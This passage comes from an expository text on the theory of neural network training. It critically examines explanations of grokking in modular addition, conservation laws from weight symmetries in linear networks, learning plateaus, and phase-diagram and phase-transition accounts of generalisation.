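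Hwang and Park trained each task 20 times from different random starts and plotted the violation against the epoch. Runs whose violation fell below a certain level reached perfect test accuracy, and runs that stayed above it did not, though the boundary was not perfectly sharp. They conclude that the measure can predict generalisation.

### Does obeying the laws explain success?

If a network gives nearly all its probability to the right answer on every pair, its predictions for (x, y) and (y, x) are nearly identical, as are its predictions for (x + y) + z and x + (y + z). A network that succeeds at the task therefore barely violates commutativity or associativity, and a plot of violation against performance would show a threshold even if these laws played no part in how the network learned.

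The implication also runs the other way for a network that has memorised its examples. Suppose that 60 + 80 is missing from the training set but 30 + 50 = 80, 60 + 30 = 90 and 90 + 50 = 27 are in it. Associativity then requires

$$60+80=60+(30+50)=(60+30)+50=90+50=27$$

If a random training set contains 30% of the pairs, about three of the 113 ways to split 80 into two numbers provide the necessary sums. Commutativity raises the share of known sums to 51%, because a sum is known if either order is in the training set, and this raises the number of usable splits to about 15. A network that fits its examples and obeys both laws exactly must therefore get practically every pair right.

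This calculation helps to explain why part of an addition table can determine the rest. But it also means the three-stage account nearly fails the restatement test. Once a network has memorised its examples, obeying the laws on unseen pairs is almost the same as getting those pairs right, so why training leads to obeying the laws is as puzzling as why it leads to correct answers.

The timing would be stronger evidence if the violation fell well before test accuracy rose. Hwang and Park report that the two change at the same time, as one would expect if both measured the same change. They also give two accounts of what the colour of a point in their plots shows. In the main text, it shows whether the run ultimately solved the task, but in the appendix, it shows whether the run had solved it by that epoch. Every run starts with a high violation, including those that later succeed, so a threshold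 that separates the colours fits the appendix's account better. If that account is right, the plots show that networks which already generalise obey the laws, not that obeying the laws predicts generalisation.

In most of their runs, test accuracy was already perfect before the embeddings shrank to a few dimensions, so the network did not need a tidy circle to succeed. The waves could still have formed early. Nanda and colleagues found the trigonometric method forming thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped, when much of the memorised solution was still in the weights and could have hidden a circle.

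Hwang and Park tested whether weight decay is the cause by training a network without it, and the network still reached perfect test accuracy. But this was a two-layer network without attention, trained on 80% of the pairs, and generalisation is much easier with that much data. The result is consistent with Gromov's, but it cannot show that weight decay was unimportant in a transformer trained on 30%.

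Their interventions are the best evidence for a causal role. When they added the violation of the laws to the loss, the networks generalised sooner on the algebraic, graph and comparison tasks. In the setting without weight decay, this cut the time to generalise by a factor of up to 100. Penalties that favour embeddings with few dimensions also helped, but less. GrokFast, a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, sped up some tasks and delayed others.

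These experiments show that encouraging a network to obey the laws can make it generalise sooner. However, the added term also gives the network information that an ordinary run lacks. A penalty for violating commutativity trains it to give 60 + 80 and 80 + 60 the same answer, so if one of them is a training example, the penalty in effect supplies the other. Power and colleagues had already found that networks generalise sooner with more data. The speed-up would therefore be likely even if ordinary networks came to obey the laws only at the end of learning addition. The extra information also makes the comparison with the other methods uneven, since a preference for few dimensions carries no information about which pairs share an answer.

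### Other operations that obey both laws

Addition modulo p is not the only commutative and associative operation. Multiplication modulo p has both properties, as Hwang and Park's list of tasks shows, but with p = 113 it gives 54 for 60 and 80, where addition gives 27. Taking the larger of two numbers also has both properties, and so does always answering 0. A network could therefore satisfy both properties exactly and still be wrong on nearly every pair. Only the training examples rule out these other operations.

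The laws also do not explain the circle. Hwang and Park offer a proposition that if the numbers 0 to p − 1 lie in a one-dimensional compact abelian group, they lie on a closed curve that winds like a helix. An abelian group is commutative, and a compact one-dimensional group is, roughly, a curve of finite extent. Their proof also assumes that the curve is in one piece, and the only such group is the circle. The proposition therefore assumes the shape it should explain. Without that assumption the conclusion fails, because the network that stores the addition table in 25,538 neurons satisfies both laws on every pair and has no circle in its weights.

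## Conserved quantities and phase space in linear networks

Commutativity and associativity are symmetries of a task. A network's weights also have symmetries, which hold whatever the task is and limit the paths that training can take. We can see how in a network with two weights, because its training can be solved by hand.

### Two weights and a conserved quantity

The network multiplies its input x by a weight w₁, then multiplies the result by a weight w₂, so its output is w₂w₁x. Researchers call it a linear network because it has no nonlinear function between its layers. Suppose that the correct output is always sx, where the target slope s is a positive number. If the squares of the inputs average 1, half the average squared error is

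$$L=\tfrac12\,(s-w_1w_2)^2$$

Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the product w₁w₂ unchanged, so the loss doesn't change. The same is true if we multiply w₁ by any positive factor and divide w₂ by it. Since that factor can be as close to 1 as we like, the symmetry is continuous, unlike exchanging two neurons, which is a discrete symmetry.

Under gradient flow, the two weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=(s-w_1w_2)\,w_2,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=(s-w_1w_2)\,w_1$$

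The square of w₁ changes at 2w₁ times the rate of w₁ itself, which comes to 2(s − w₁w₂)w₁w₂. The same calculation for w₂ gives the same rate. The two squares therefore rise and fall together, and their difference

$$C=w_1^2-w_2^2$$

keeps its starting value throughout training. Physicists call such a quantity conserved. The energy of a pendulum without friction is an example.

C determines which solution training reaches. The loss is zero for each of the infinitely many pairs of weights with product s. Take s = 1 and start from w₁ = 1.25 and w₂ = 0.25, so C = 1.5. The only positive weights with a product of 1 and this value of C are about 1.41 and 0.71, so training must end there. But every pair with a product of 1 gives the same output for every input, so C explains the network's final weights but not its final behaviour.

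### What breaks the conservation law

With weight decay of strength λ, the terms that come from the loss still cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=-2\lambda C$$

So C shrinks as e^(−2λt), whatever the target slope, and the two weights approach the same size.

Finite steps also change C. Let η be the step size and r = s − w₁w₂ the remaining error in the slope. One step of gradient descent turns w₁ into w₁ + ηrw₂ and w₂ into w₂ + ηrw₁, and the new value of C is

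$$(w_1+\eta r w_2)^2-(w_2+\eta r w_1)^2=\big(1-\eta^2(s-w_1w_2)^2\big)\,C$$

From the starting weights of 1.25 and 0.25, a step with η = 0.1 lowers C by about 0.5%. A step a tenth of that size lowers C by a hundredth as much, but the run needs ten times as many steps, so C falls by about a tenth as much over the whole run. C is conserved exactly only in the limit of infinitely small steps.

Large steps can change C a great deal. Near a solution, each step multiplies the remaining distance in the steepest direction by 1 minus η times the curvature of the loss, so training can settle only where the curvature is at most 2/η. In this network the curvature at a solution is w₁² + w₂², which is 2.5 at the solution gradient flow reaches, where the weights are 1.41 and 0.71. With η = 0.9 the limit is 2.22, so gradient descent cannot settle there.

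Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, study this same network with large steps. The weights jump back and forth across the solutions, and C shrinks until they can settle. At any stable end point

$$|C|\le 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta^2}-s^2}$$

For s = 1 and η = 0.9, this limit is 0.97. In all three of their runs, with s = 1 and step sizes from 0.90 to 0.96, C settled at the limit.

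### Tests on image networks

The two-weight law is the simplest case of a more general law. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) identify three continuous symmetries common in large networks. Gradient flow conserves a quantity for each symmetry.

| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Conserved under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number to a set of weights | Before a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | The sum of the weights |
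| Multiply a set of weights by a positive number | Before batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's input to a standard spread | The sum of their squares |
| Multiply the weights into a neuron by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number | Around a ReLU neuron | The difference between the two sums of squares |

Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network with millions of weights, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. With ordinary step sizes, the conservation laws of gradient flow did not hold. But they had also derived equations for how finite steps and weight decay should change each quantity, and the measured curves followed these equations almost exactly. For a version of the network with batch normalisation, the equations cover 12,751 combinations of weights.

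Only some of these equations can be used to make predictions before training starts. The sum of the weights before a softmax should shrink as e^(−λt), so it can be calculated from the starting weights. The equations for the squares show how the gradients change the conserved quantity, but using them also requires the size of the gradients throughout the run, which Kunin and colleagues had to measure during training.

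Batch normalisation shows how a symmetry can affect training even when its conservation law fails. Multiplying the weights by a positive number does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, every finite gradient step then lengthens this vector, while weight decay shortens it. When the two effects balance, the vector keeps rotating at a rate of √(2λ/η), where λ is the weight decay coefficient and η is the learning rate. This rate does not depend on the content of the training images.

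Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, point out that a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of training. They multiplied the starting weights of a VGG-11 network with batch normalisation by a constant. This left the initial loss unchanged, but the loss then followed a different curve during training. The two-weight network behaves in the same way. Starting weights of 0.0316 and 0.0316 have the same product as 1 and 0.001, and the symmetry turns one pair into the other. With s = 1, gradient flow brings the product to half its target in 3.45 units of time from the equal weights and in 0.60 from the unequal ones.

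Tanaka and Kunin describe training in terms of mechanics, where the loss corresponds to potential energy and the update rule to kinetic energy. A finite step adds something like inertia. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that every continuous symmetry of a mechanical system's kinetic and potential energy taken together has a conserved quantity. Multiplying the weights by a constant also changes how fast they move, so it changes the kinetic energy even when the loss stays the same. Tanaka and Kunin therefore extend Noether's theorem to describe how the quantity changes when only the loss has the symmetry.

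They also tested whether these changes affect what a network learns. After every step, they reset the length of each filter (a small set of weights that the network slides across the image) to its starting value. With a step size of 0.001, this made almost no difference. At 0.03, networks with free filter lengths reached higher test accuracy than networks with fixed ones. They suggest that longer filters turn less with each step, so growth in length automatically reduces the effective step size after large gradients. Breaking the conservation law therefore affects behaviour somewhat, whereas the exact value of C in the two-weight network did not affect the final output.

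### Does the symmetry explain the conservation?

What training conserves depends on more than the symmetry. Rescaling the weights slightly moves them in the direction (w₁, −w₂). The loss doesn't change in that direction, so its gradient is perpendicular to (w₁, −w₂). Gradient flow moves along the gradient, so it has no component in that direction. C stays constant because (w₁, −w₂) also happens to be the direction in which C rises fastest.

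Changing the update rule, for example to Adam, changes the conserved quantity even though the loss and its symmetry stay the same. Without its memory of past gradients, Adam moves every weight at the same speed. Both weights in the example then grow by equal amounts, so training conserves w₁ − w₂ instead of w₁² − w₂². Starting from 1.25 and 0.25, the weights end near 1.62 and 0.62 under this rule, and near 1.41 and 0.71 under gradient flow.

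Some symmetries give no conserved quantity even under gradient flow. A linear network with two neurons in its middle layer has four independent continuous symmetries but only three conserved quantities. The symmetry that rotates the two neurons into each other has no corresponding conserved quantity. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis explain that a symmetry gives a conserved quantity if it changes the weights in the direction in which some quantity rises fastest, and that no quantity rises fastest in the direction of this rotation.

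If the question includes the update rule, though, the symmetry explains why training on different data conserves the same quantity, much as Lange's torus explains why different pendulums have at least four equilibria. The derivation of C never uses the value of s, and it works for any loss that depends only on the product w₁w₂. This explanation passes the constraint test for gradient flow. It also does well on the what-if test, because the same calculation gives the correct change in C when someone adds weight decay or takes finite steps.

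The direction test needs more care here because the rescaling symmetry and the conservation of C imply each other. If gradient flow conserves C from every starting point, the loss must have the symmetry. But the loss has this symmetry before training begins, because the network's designer chose to multiply w₁ by w₂. The conservation results from that design and the update rule, and doesn't explain either of them.

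### A map of all possible runs

The phase space of the two-weight network is a plane with one point for each pair of weights. Gradient flow moves each point along a curve w₁² − w₂² = C, because C is constant. The zero-loss solutions form the curve w₁w₂ = s, which has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative.

Training also stops at the origin, where both weights are zero. The network outputs 0 for every input there, and its loss is ½s². The origin is a saddle. Close to it, the sum of the weights grows as e^(st), while their difference shrinks as e^(−st). A network that starts with w₂ = −w₁ has a sum of zero, so it converges to the origin. All other starting points lead to a solution in which both weights have the same sign as their initial sum.

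This explains why gradient flow from random weights practically always succeeds on this task. The starting points that fail form a single line in the plane, and the chance of starting exactly on that line is zero. Studying an individual run could not establish this.

Lyon and Colyvan (2007), in *The Explanatory Power of Phase Spaces*, argue that phase spaces explain facts that seem to have no other explanation. Their example is Hénon and Heiles's 1964 model of a star moving in a plane around the centre of a galaxy. The star's motion tends to be regular at low energy and chaotic at high energy. In chaotic motion, tiny differences between two starting states grow until the motion is unpredictable.

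The star's state consists of two numbers for its position and two for its momentum, so the phase space has four dimensions. Physicists cut a plane through this space and mark a dot wherever a path crosses it. The dots form orderly patterns when the motion is regular and scatter when it is chaotic. At an energy of 1/6 in the model's units, nearly every state leads to chaotic motion. The chaotic regions shrink as the energy falls, until nearly every state leads to regular motion at 1/16. Lyon and Colyvan think the explanation lies in this structure. They doubt that studying orbits one by one in ordinary space would count as an explanation, because the result would be so piecemeal.

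Lyon and Colyvan's argument is part of a dispute over whether mathematical objects exist. The philosopher Hartry Field denies that they do and has tried to show that science can do without them. Lyon and Colyvan reply that if he gives up phase spaces, he loses explanations. They accept that the mathematics explains nothing about stars without principles connecting the two. But they think these principles are themselves mathematical and only carry the explanation over to the stars.

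Saatsi (2017), in *Dynamical Systems Theory and Explanatory Indispensability*, agrees that we need phase spaces to present such explanations, but he doubts that the mathematics itself is explanatory. A tendency to move chaotically is a fact about many possible orbits, so any explanation of it must mention orbits that no star follows. The points of the phase space represent these possibilities, much as numbers represent lengths. Information about how the motion depends on the energy and the starting state explains the tendency. Saatsi also considers a stronger argument based on attractors, the sets of states towards which a system moves in the long run, and concludes that this argument does not show that mathematical objects exist either.

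Saatsi's reading suits networks particularly well because we can set two weights to any values and train the network from there, whereas we cannot move a star to another point in its phase space. Each path on the map represents an experiment we could run. Lyon and Colyvan are still right that separate runs could not replace the map, since a million successes would not show which starting points fail. We can judge an explanation of a network without settling whether mathematical objects exist, because both sides value the map for its information about other possible runs, and the what-if test checks whether that information is correct.

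### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

The map also explains the timing of learning. Suppose the two weights start equal and positive, so that C = 0 and they remain equal. Write u for their product, which is the slope the network has learned so far. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=w_2\frac{dw_1}{dt}+w_1\frac{dw_2}{dt}=(s-u)(w_1^2+w_2^2)=2u(s-u)$$

When u is small it grows slowly, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. As the weights grow, they speed each other up, until u approaches s and the error runs out. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

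$$u(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/u_0-1)\,e^{-2st}}$$

where u₀ is the starting product. It reaches half the target at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$$

With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.45 in the first two units of time, then from 0.45 to 0.03 in the next two. The network is near the saddle during the flat stretch, or plateau.

Unlike the S-shaped curve fitted to test accuracy, this formula takes its numbers from the data and the starting weights, so it also predicts what happens when someone changes them:

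| Network | Time to half the target |
|---|---|
| s = 1, equal weights, u₀ = 0.001 | 3.45 |
| s = 2, equal weights, u₀ = 0.001 | 1.90 |
| s = 1, equal weights, u₀ = 0.000001 | 6.91 |
| s = 1, weights of 1 and 0.001 | 0.60 |
| s = 1, a single weight that starts at 0.001 | 0.69 |

Starting a thousand times closer to zero doubles the wait, but the climb from 10% to 90% of the target still takes 2.2 units of time. The plateau disappears if one of the weights starts large, or if the network has only one weight. Weight decay changes the equation to du/dt = 2u(s − λ − u). The network then learns more slowly and stops at a slope of s − λ, short of the target. If λ is greater than s, the slope shrinks to zero.

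*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives exact solutions for linear networks with several layers and many inputs and outputs. These networks also show long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error. The networks learn the singular value decomposition of the relation between inputs and outputs one mode at a time (see the review chapter *Neural networks*, 2023). This decomposition splits the relation into separate patterns, called modes, each with its own strength. In the simplest case, with two layers and suitable inputs and starting weights, each mode behaves like a two-weight network whose target slope s is the mode's strength.

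Stronger modes are therefore learned first. If two modes have strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.001, they reach half their targets at times 1.90 and 3.45, a gap of 1.55. If they start at 0.000001, the gap widens to 3.28 and the loss falls in two more distinct steps. With a single layer of weights, each mode would reach half its target at about 0.69 whatever its strength, so stronger modes would not come first. Consistent with this, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), a later paper on how people acquire concepts, reports that deep linear networks, but not shallow ones, separate concepts level by level, from broad categories to narrower ones.

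The account passes the component test for these networks because researchers can read the weights, the learned slope and the strength of each mode from the network or its data. It is harder to say what the terms correspond to in a nonlinear network.

### Plateaus from interchangeable neurons

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, try to extend this picture to most common types of network by using the symmetry that exchanges neurons. They treat a layer as a collection of interchangeable units, such as neurons or attention heads. They assume that all the weights start close to zero, that the output varies smoothly with the weights, and that a unit's gradient vanishes when its own weights are all zero. Apart from a constant and terms of third order or higher, the output is then

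$$\sum_i w_i^{\top}A(x)\,w_i$$

where w_i lists the weights of unit i, and the matrix A(x) depends on the type of network and the input. The two-weight network has one unit, and its matrix is

$$A(x)=\frac{x}{2}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The formula then gives w₁w₂x exactly. For a layer of neurons with a smooth activation function, it gives a sum of such products, so the layer starts out as a linear network. An attention head initially averages its inputs, because the weights that determine where it attends appear only in fourth-order terms.

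The exchange symmetry does less of the work than the paper's opening summary suggests. The condition on the gradients already removes the first-order terms and all products between the weights of different units. What the symmetry adds is that every unit has the same matrix A(x). This is still useful, because the output then depends on the weights only through

$$M=\sum_i w_iw_i^{\top}$$

whose size stays the same however many units the layer has. Exchanging units is not a continuous change, so it gives no conserved quantity like C. It simplifies training by reducing the number of quantities that anyone has to follow.

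If the matrices A(x) for different examples share the same eigenvectors, the strengths of the features in M follow the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations that compete or cooperate. When the features do not affect one another, each strength grows along the same kind of S-shaped curve as u. A feature appears after a time of roughly log(1/ε) divided by its growth rate, where ε is the scale of the starting weights. As ε shrinks, the gaps between these times grow without limit, and the loss falls in separate steps.

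Ziyin and colleagues use the same steps to explain why the loss in some runs follows a smooth power law instead. Suppose the k-th strongest feature has growth rate proportional to k^(−α₂) and contributes an amount proportional to k^(−α₁) to the loss. With very many features and very small starting weights, the steps merge, and the remaining loss after training time τ, measured in units of ln(1/ε), is proportional to

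$$\tau^{-(\alpha_1-1)/\alpha_2}$$

For example, if many separate two-weight networks have target slopes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their growth rates fall as 1/k and their contributions to the loss as 1/k². The total loss then falls as a power of training time with exponent −1, so doubling the training time halves the loss. This law applies to time within one run and doesn't cover the better-known scaling laws, which relate the loss of trained networks to their size or the amount of data.

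The power law in the loss also depends on the assumption that the features' growth rates and contributions follow power laws. Ziyin and colleagues derive A(x) from the type of network, but they don't derive this assumption from real data. They built a network with wave-shaped inputs to meet the assumption, and its loss fell with about the predicted exponent. An ordinary network trained on the raw inputs for the same task did not follow a power law. So the theory explains how a power law in the features becomes a power law in the loss, but not why the features should follow one.

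The approximation worked well under the conditions it requires. Ziyin and colleagues trained a network with one layer of neurons, a convolutional network and two kinds of attention layer, each with three optimisers, on targets that had the quadratic form. With a starting scale of 0.01, the approximation tracked all of them closely, even under Adam, which the theory does not cover. At a scale of 0.2 it visibly failed, as expected if the explanation depends on small starting weights. These results are good evidence that the account passes the what-if test. It also passes the component test, because anyone can calculate M from the weights at any moment. However, the theorem does not cover ReLU neurons, which are not smooth at zero, and some plateaus in the experiments did not come from the quadratic terms.

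These plateaus all occur in the training loss, whereas the long wait in grokking begins after the training loss has fallen. The two-weight network has no such wait, because a single example with a nonzero input fixes the target slope, so a network that fits that example is right on every other input too. A theory that explains the wait in grokking has to distinguish between solutions that fit the training examples equally well. Ziyin and colleagues leave open whether their picture of competing features predicts anything about generalisation.

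## Phase diagrams and phase transitions in grokking

The same network can memorise, grok or generalise almost immediately, depending on how researchers train it. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) recorded which outcome followed from each combination of training settings. They plotted the results in phase diagrams, named after the charts that show the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or vapour. They also proposed a theory of why networks generalise at all, meant to derive the outcome from the training data.

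### Four outcomes on a map

Most of the diagrams come from a simple network that adds whole numbers from 0 to 9, without taking a remainder. Each number has an embedding, which in these experiments is a single trainable value. The network adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Liu and colleagues count i + j and j + i as one example, so there are 55 in all. They trained on 45 and kept 10 for validation.

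They then varied the decoder's weight decay and its learning rate (the size of its training steps). For each combination they recorded when accuracy passed 90% on the two sets, and sorted the runs by these rules:

| Phase | Fits the training set within 100,000 steps | Generalises within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
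| Memorisation | Yes | No | None to measure |
| Confusion | No | No | None to measure |

A decoder with a high learning rate memorised its training set when weight decay was low and failed to fit even that set when weight decay was high. Grokking occurred between the comprehension and memorisation phases, which suggested to Liu and colleagues that it results from badly chosen hyperparameters. They could also remove it with enough dropout, which made a transformer trained on addition modulo 53 generalise in under 1,000 steps.

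Unlike the freezing point of water, the borders between these phases depend partly on convention. The best-known run of Power and colleagues took nearly 1,000,000 steps to generalise, so under these rules it would count as memorisation. When Liu and colleagues drew a similar diagram for images of handwritten digits, they lowered the accuracy needed for generalisation to 60%.

Saying that a run grokked because its settings lie in the grokking region fails the restatement test, since the region is just the set of settings at which runs grokked. The diagram is more useful for comparing settings. It shows that a given run would have generalised sooner if its decoder had learned more slowly, so it passes the what-if test for the network it maps. These comparisons may not carry over to other networks. Some weight decay in the decoder made the transformer generalise much faster, which Liu and colleagues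 note is contrary to what they saw in the simple network.

### Parallelograms

The theory starts from what the decoder receives. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. The decoder gets only the sum of two embeddings, so if

$$E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$$

it must give the same answer to both, and that answer is right. Four embeddings that satisfy such an equation form a parallelogram. Training creates parallelograms when two examples with the same answer are both in the training set. If the decoder fits both examples perfectly, and never gives the same output for two different inputs, the two sums of embeddings have to be equal.

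Liu and colleagues turn this into an effective theory, which is a physicist's term for a simple model that stands in for a complicated process. They assume that the embeddings, once rescaled to a standard spread, follow gradient flow on the loss

$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k|E_k|^2}\cdot\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P}\big|E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n\big|^2$$

where P contains every pair of training examples, i + j and m + n, that have the same answer. This flow conserves the sum of the embeddings and the sum of their squares, so they can't satisfy the equations by all shrinking to zero.

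With enough equations, the embeddings must lie at equal distances along a line. For example, the numbers 0 to 5 give 21 possible examples, and training on seven of them is enough: 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3. (Liu and colleagues count eight because they list 2 + 4 twice.) If E₀ is at 0 and E₁ is at 1, the first two examples put E₂ at 2, and the other five then put E₃, E₄ and E₅ at 3, 4 and 5. Only the line's starting point and spacing remain free.

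For the numbers 0 to 9, the chance that a random training set fixes the line in this way rises steeply when the set contains about 40% of the examples. Liu and colleagues trained networks on sets of different sizes and measured how long it took for 95% of the possible parallelograms to form. This time increased sharply near the same fraction. The theory also explains why training takes longer with less data. The last departures from the line shrink as e^(−λ₃t), where λ₃ is the smallest rate at which the embeddings move into place under the theory's equations, and λ₃ tends to be lower for smaller training sets. The trained networks followed this trend, although the predicted number of steps was only roughly right.

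This is a real explanation of why the simple network's embeddings form a line. It begins with the list of training examples, so it passes the restatement test. Its terms are the network's own embeddings, and it correctly predicts the effect of removing data. But it covers less than the diagrams do, for four reasons:

- **Answers.** A line does not guarantee correct answers. Only 0 + 0 equals 0, so a network that never trained on this example has no way of knowing which output stands for 0.
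- **The decoder.** The decoder's learning rate and weight decay don't appear in the theory. The diagrams used 45 of the 55 examples, or 82%, where the theory predicts a line almost regardless of which examples they are. Yet many of those runs memorised. Liu and colleagues explain this informally as a competition in which a fast decoder fits the training set before the embeddings have arranged themselves.
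- **Larger numbers.** The figure of 0.4 belongs to the numbers 0 to 9. For 0 to 99, a line requires 98 independent equations, and 10% of the 5,050 possible examples already provide at least 306 equations. The critical fraction should therefore be much lower.
- **Modular addition.** The equations have no useful solution here. Each number would have to lie halfway between its two neighbours, which puts all of them on a line, but 0 would also have to lie halfway between p − 1 and 1. This is possible only if all the embeddings are the same.

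The transformer that Liu and colleagues trained arranged its embeddings in a circle. They suggest extending the theory with a different measure of distance, under which two sums of embeddings count as close if the decoder treats them alike. This measure would suit the pizza method, where the midpoints of pairs with the same sum lie on one line but do not coincide.

### What physicists mean by a phase transition

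Liu and colleagues call the sharp change at 0.4 a phase transition, a term that has a stricter meaning in physics. There, a phase transition occurs where an order parameter, or its rate of change, jumps as a control parameter varies. An order parameter is a measured quantity that takes markedly different values in two phases. For example, water at normal pressure is liquid at 99 °C and vapour at 101 °C, and the vapour is over a thousand times less dense. In this case the order parameter is density and the control parameter is temperature.

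Strictly speaking, no finite amount of water can do this, because the laws that govern its molecules are smooth. The jump exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Suppose that N particles are all in state A or all in state B, and that conditions favour B by an amount x per particle. The probability of B is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-Nx}}$$

If a system of N particles follows the curve 1/(1 + e^(−Nx)), the value at x = 0.1 is 0.73 for 10 particles and 0.99995 for 100. The curve gets steeper as N grows, and in the limit of infinite N it jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. A second system could follow the curve 1/(1 + e^(−100x)) at every size. The two curves are identical at 100 particles, but only the first system has a phase transition. The second has a crossover, a change that stays gradual however large the system becomes. Physicists can't tell the two apart by measuring the curve at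 one size, so they compare several sizes, a method called finite-size scaling.

Physicists distinguish two kinds of phase transition. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps between two values, and both phases can exist side by side, like droplets in vapour. In a continuous transition, such as the loss of magnetism in hot iron, the order parameter changes without a jump, but its fluctuations grow without limit as the system gets larger.

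### Deriving a jump

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) show by calculation that the network of squaring neurons Gromov used for modular addition has a phase transition. They add random noise to gradient descent and let it run until the probability of each setting of the weights stops changing, a state called equilibrium.

Let Φ be the squared strength of one frequency in a neuron's input weights. At equilibrium, a large p makes it very unlikely that Φ is far from the lowest point of a function S. If the frequency is equally strong for both inputs, as it is at every minimum, then

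$$S(\Phi)=\Phi-u\,a^2\,\Phi^2+\frac{\gamma}{3}\Phi^3$$

The first term penalizes larger weights. The second term rewards reducing the error. In that term, a² starts at about 1 and falls as the network learns, and u increases as the noise decreases. The last term adds a further penalty on large weights.

S rises from zero at first, so Φ = 0 is always a low point. With a lot of noise it is the lowest, and the neuron has no wave in its weights. As the noise decreases, another low point forms, and it becomes as low as the first when

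$$u\,a^2=2\sqrt{\gamma/3},\qquad \Phi=\sqrt{3/\gamma}$$

The most likely value of Φ therefore jumps from 0 to √(3/γ), which makes the transition first-order. The neurons don't all switch together, because as some acquire waves, the error falls, which reduces the benefit of waves for the others. For a while, only some neurons have waves, a state that Rubin and colleagues compare to droplets in vapour. In their numerical solution for p = 401, this mixed phase lasts while the noise level falls from about 0.227 to 0.175, and the error falls by 30%.

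The derivation does well on the restatement test because the jump follows from the advantages and disadvantages of larger weights, rather than being assumed. Rubin and colleagues applied the what-if test to a different task, learning a cubic function. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, and the change was sharper in larger networks, as the theory predicts.

Some of the assumptions, however, remove what is distinctive about grokking. The modular-addition network trains on the complete addition table, so it has no unseen pairs to generalise to. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the training set with a continuum of data "washes out" the effects on generalisation, though they observed a gap between training and test performance in experiments on the cubic task. Because the theory also assumes equilibrium, it describes where training ends up at each noise level and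 can't describe a network that fits its examples early and generalises late.

The calculation needs the extra penalty as well as ordinary weight decay, because without the penalty S would fall without limit for large Φ. The value of γ determines where the jump occurs and how large it is. Rubin and colleagues chose this form of penalty for simplicity and report qualitatively similar results with a more natural one.

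### Measuring at several sizes

For the experiments in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with a single architecture, two layers and a width of 128. They used the modulus p as the system size and the fraction of the addition table in the training set as the control parameter. They measured the networks at the end of training, so they studied which networks ended up generalising, not when.

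For the order parameter, they fed each trained network pairs that it had not trained on and recorded the 128 values in its last hidden layer. They then calculated how the variance of these values divides among independent directions, and compared the five strongest directions with the rest:

$$m=\log\frac{\text{variance in the five strongest directions}}{\text{variance in all the others}}$$

m is 0 if the five directions hold half of the variance and 2.2 if they hold 90%. A network that represents numbers by a few waves should have a high m, because each wave needs only two directions.

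The main experiment covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions from 15% to 80%, with 50 random starts for each combination, or 6,500 runs for addition. As the fraction increased, m rose, more steeply for larger primes. A second experiment covered the critical region in finer steps, with six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 36% to 46%.

Bi and colleagues then looked for a common critical fraction. For each prime and fraction they calculated

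$$U=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

where the angle brackets are averages over the 50 random starts. This is a version of the Binder cumulant, which physicists use to locate transitions. If all 50 networks have the same m, U is 2/3. If five have m = 2 and the others have m = 0, U is −2.33. Multiplying every m by the same number does not change U. At the critical point of a magnet, systems of different sizes have the same pattern of fluctuations on different scales, so their curves for U cross there.

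| Measurement | Main experiment | Closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction at which the curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a transition | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The crossings did not drift significantly with p, which supports a shared boundary. Its exact position is less certain, because the main experiment included no fractions between 0.40 and 0.50, and Bi and colleagues based the 0.390 on only the main group of crossings. Their original analysis of the same task gave 0.411. The resemblance to Liu and colleagues' 0.4 is probably a coincidence, because even if the parallelogram theory could be adapted to modular addition, it would give a far lower critical fraction for primes this large.

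The original analysis also gave 0.431 for multiplication, which differs from 0.411 by less than the spread of the crossings in either case. This fits the renaming argument that multiplication without zero is addition modulo p − 1 with different symbols.

One problem with U is that it changes when the same number is added to every m, though not when every m is multiplied by the same number. If the five networks above had m = 3 and the others m = 1, U would be 0.07 instead of −2.33, although the differences between the networks would be the same. The zero point of m depends on the choice to count five directions as strong. Bi and colleagues found the same pattern with three directions, but a weaker one with ten.

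### One rival curve

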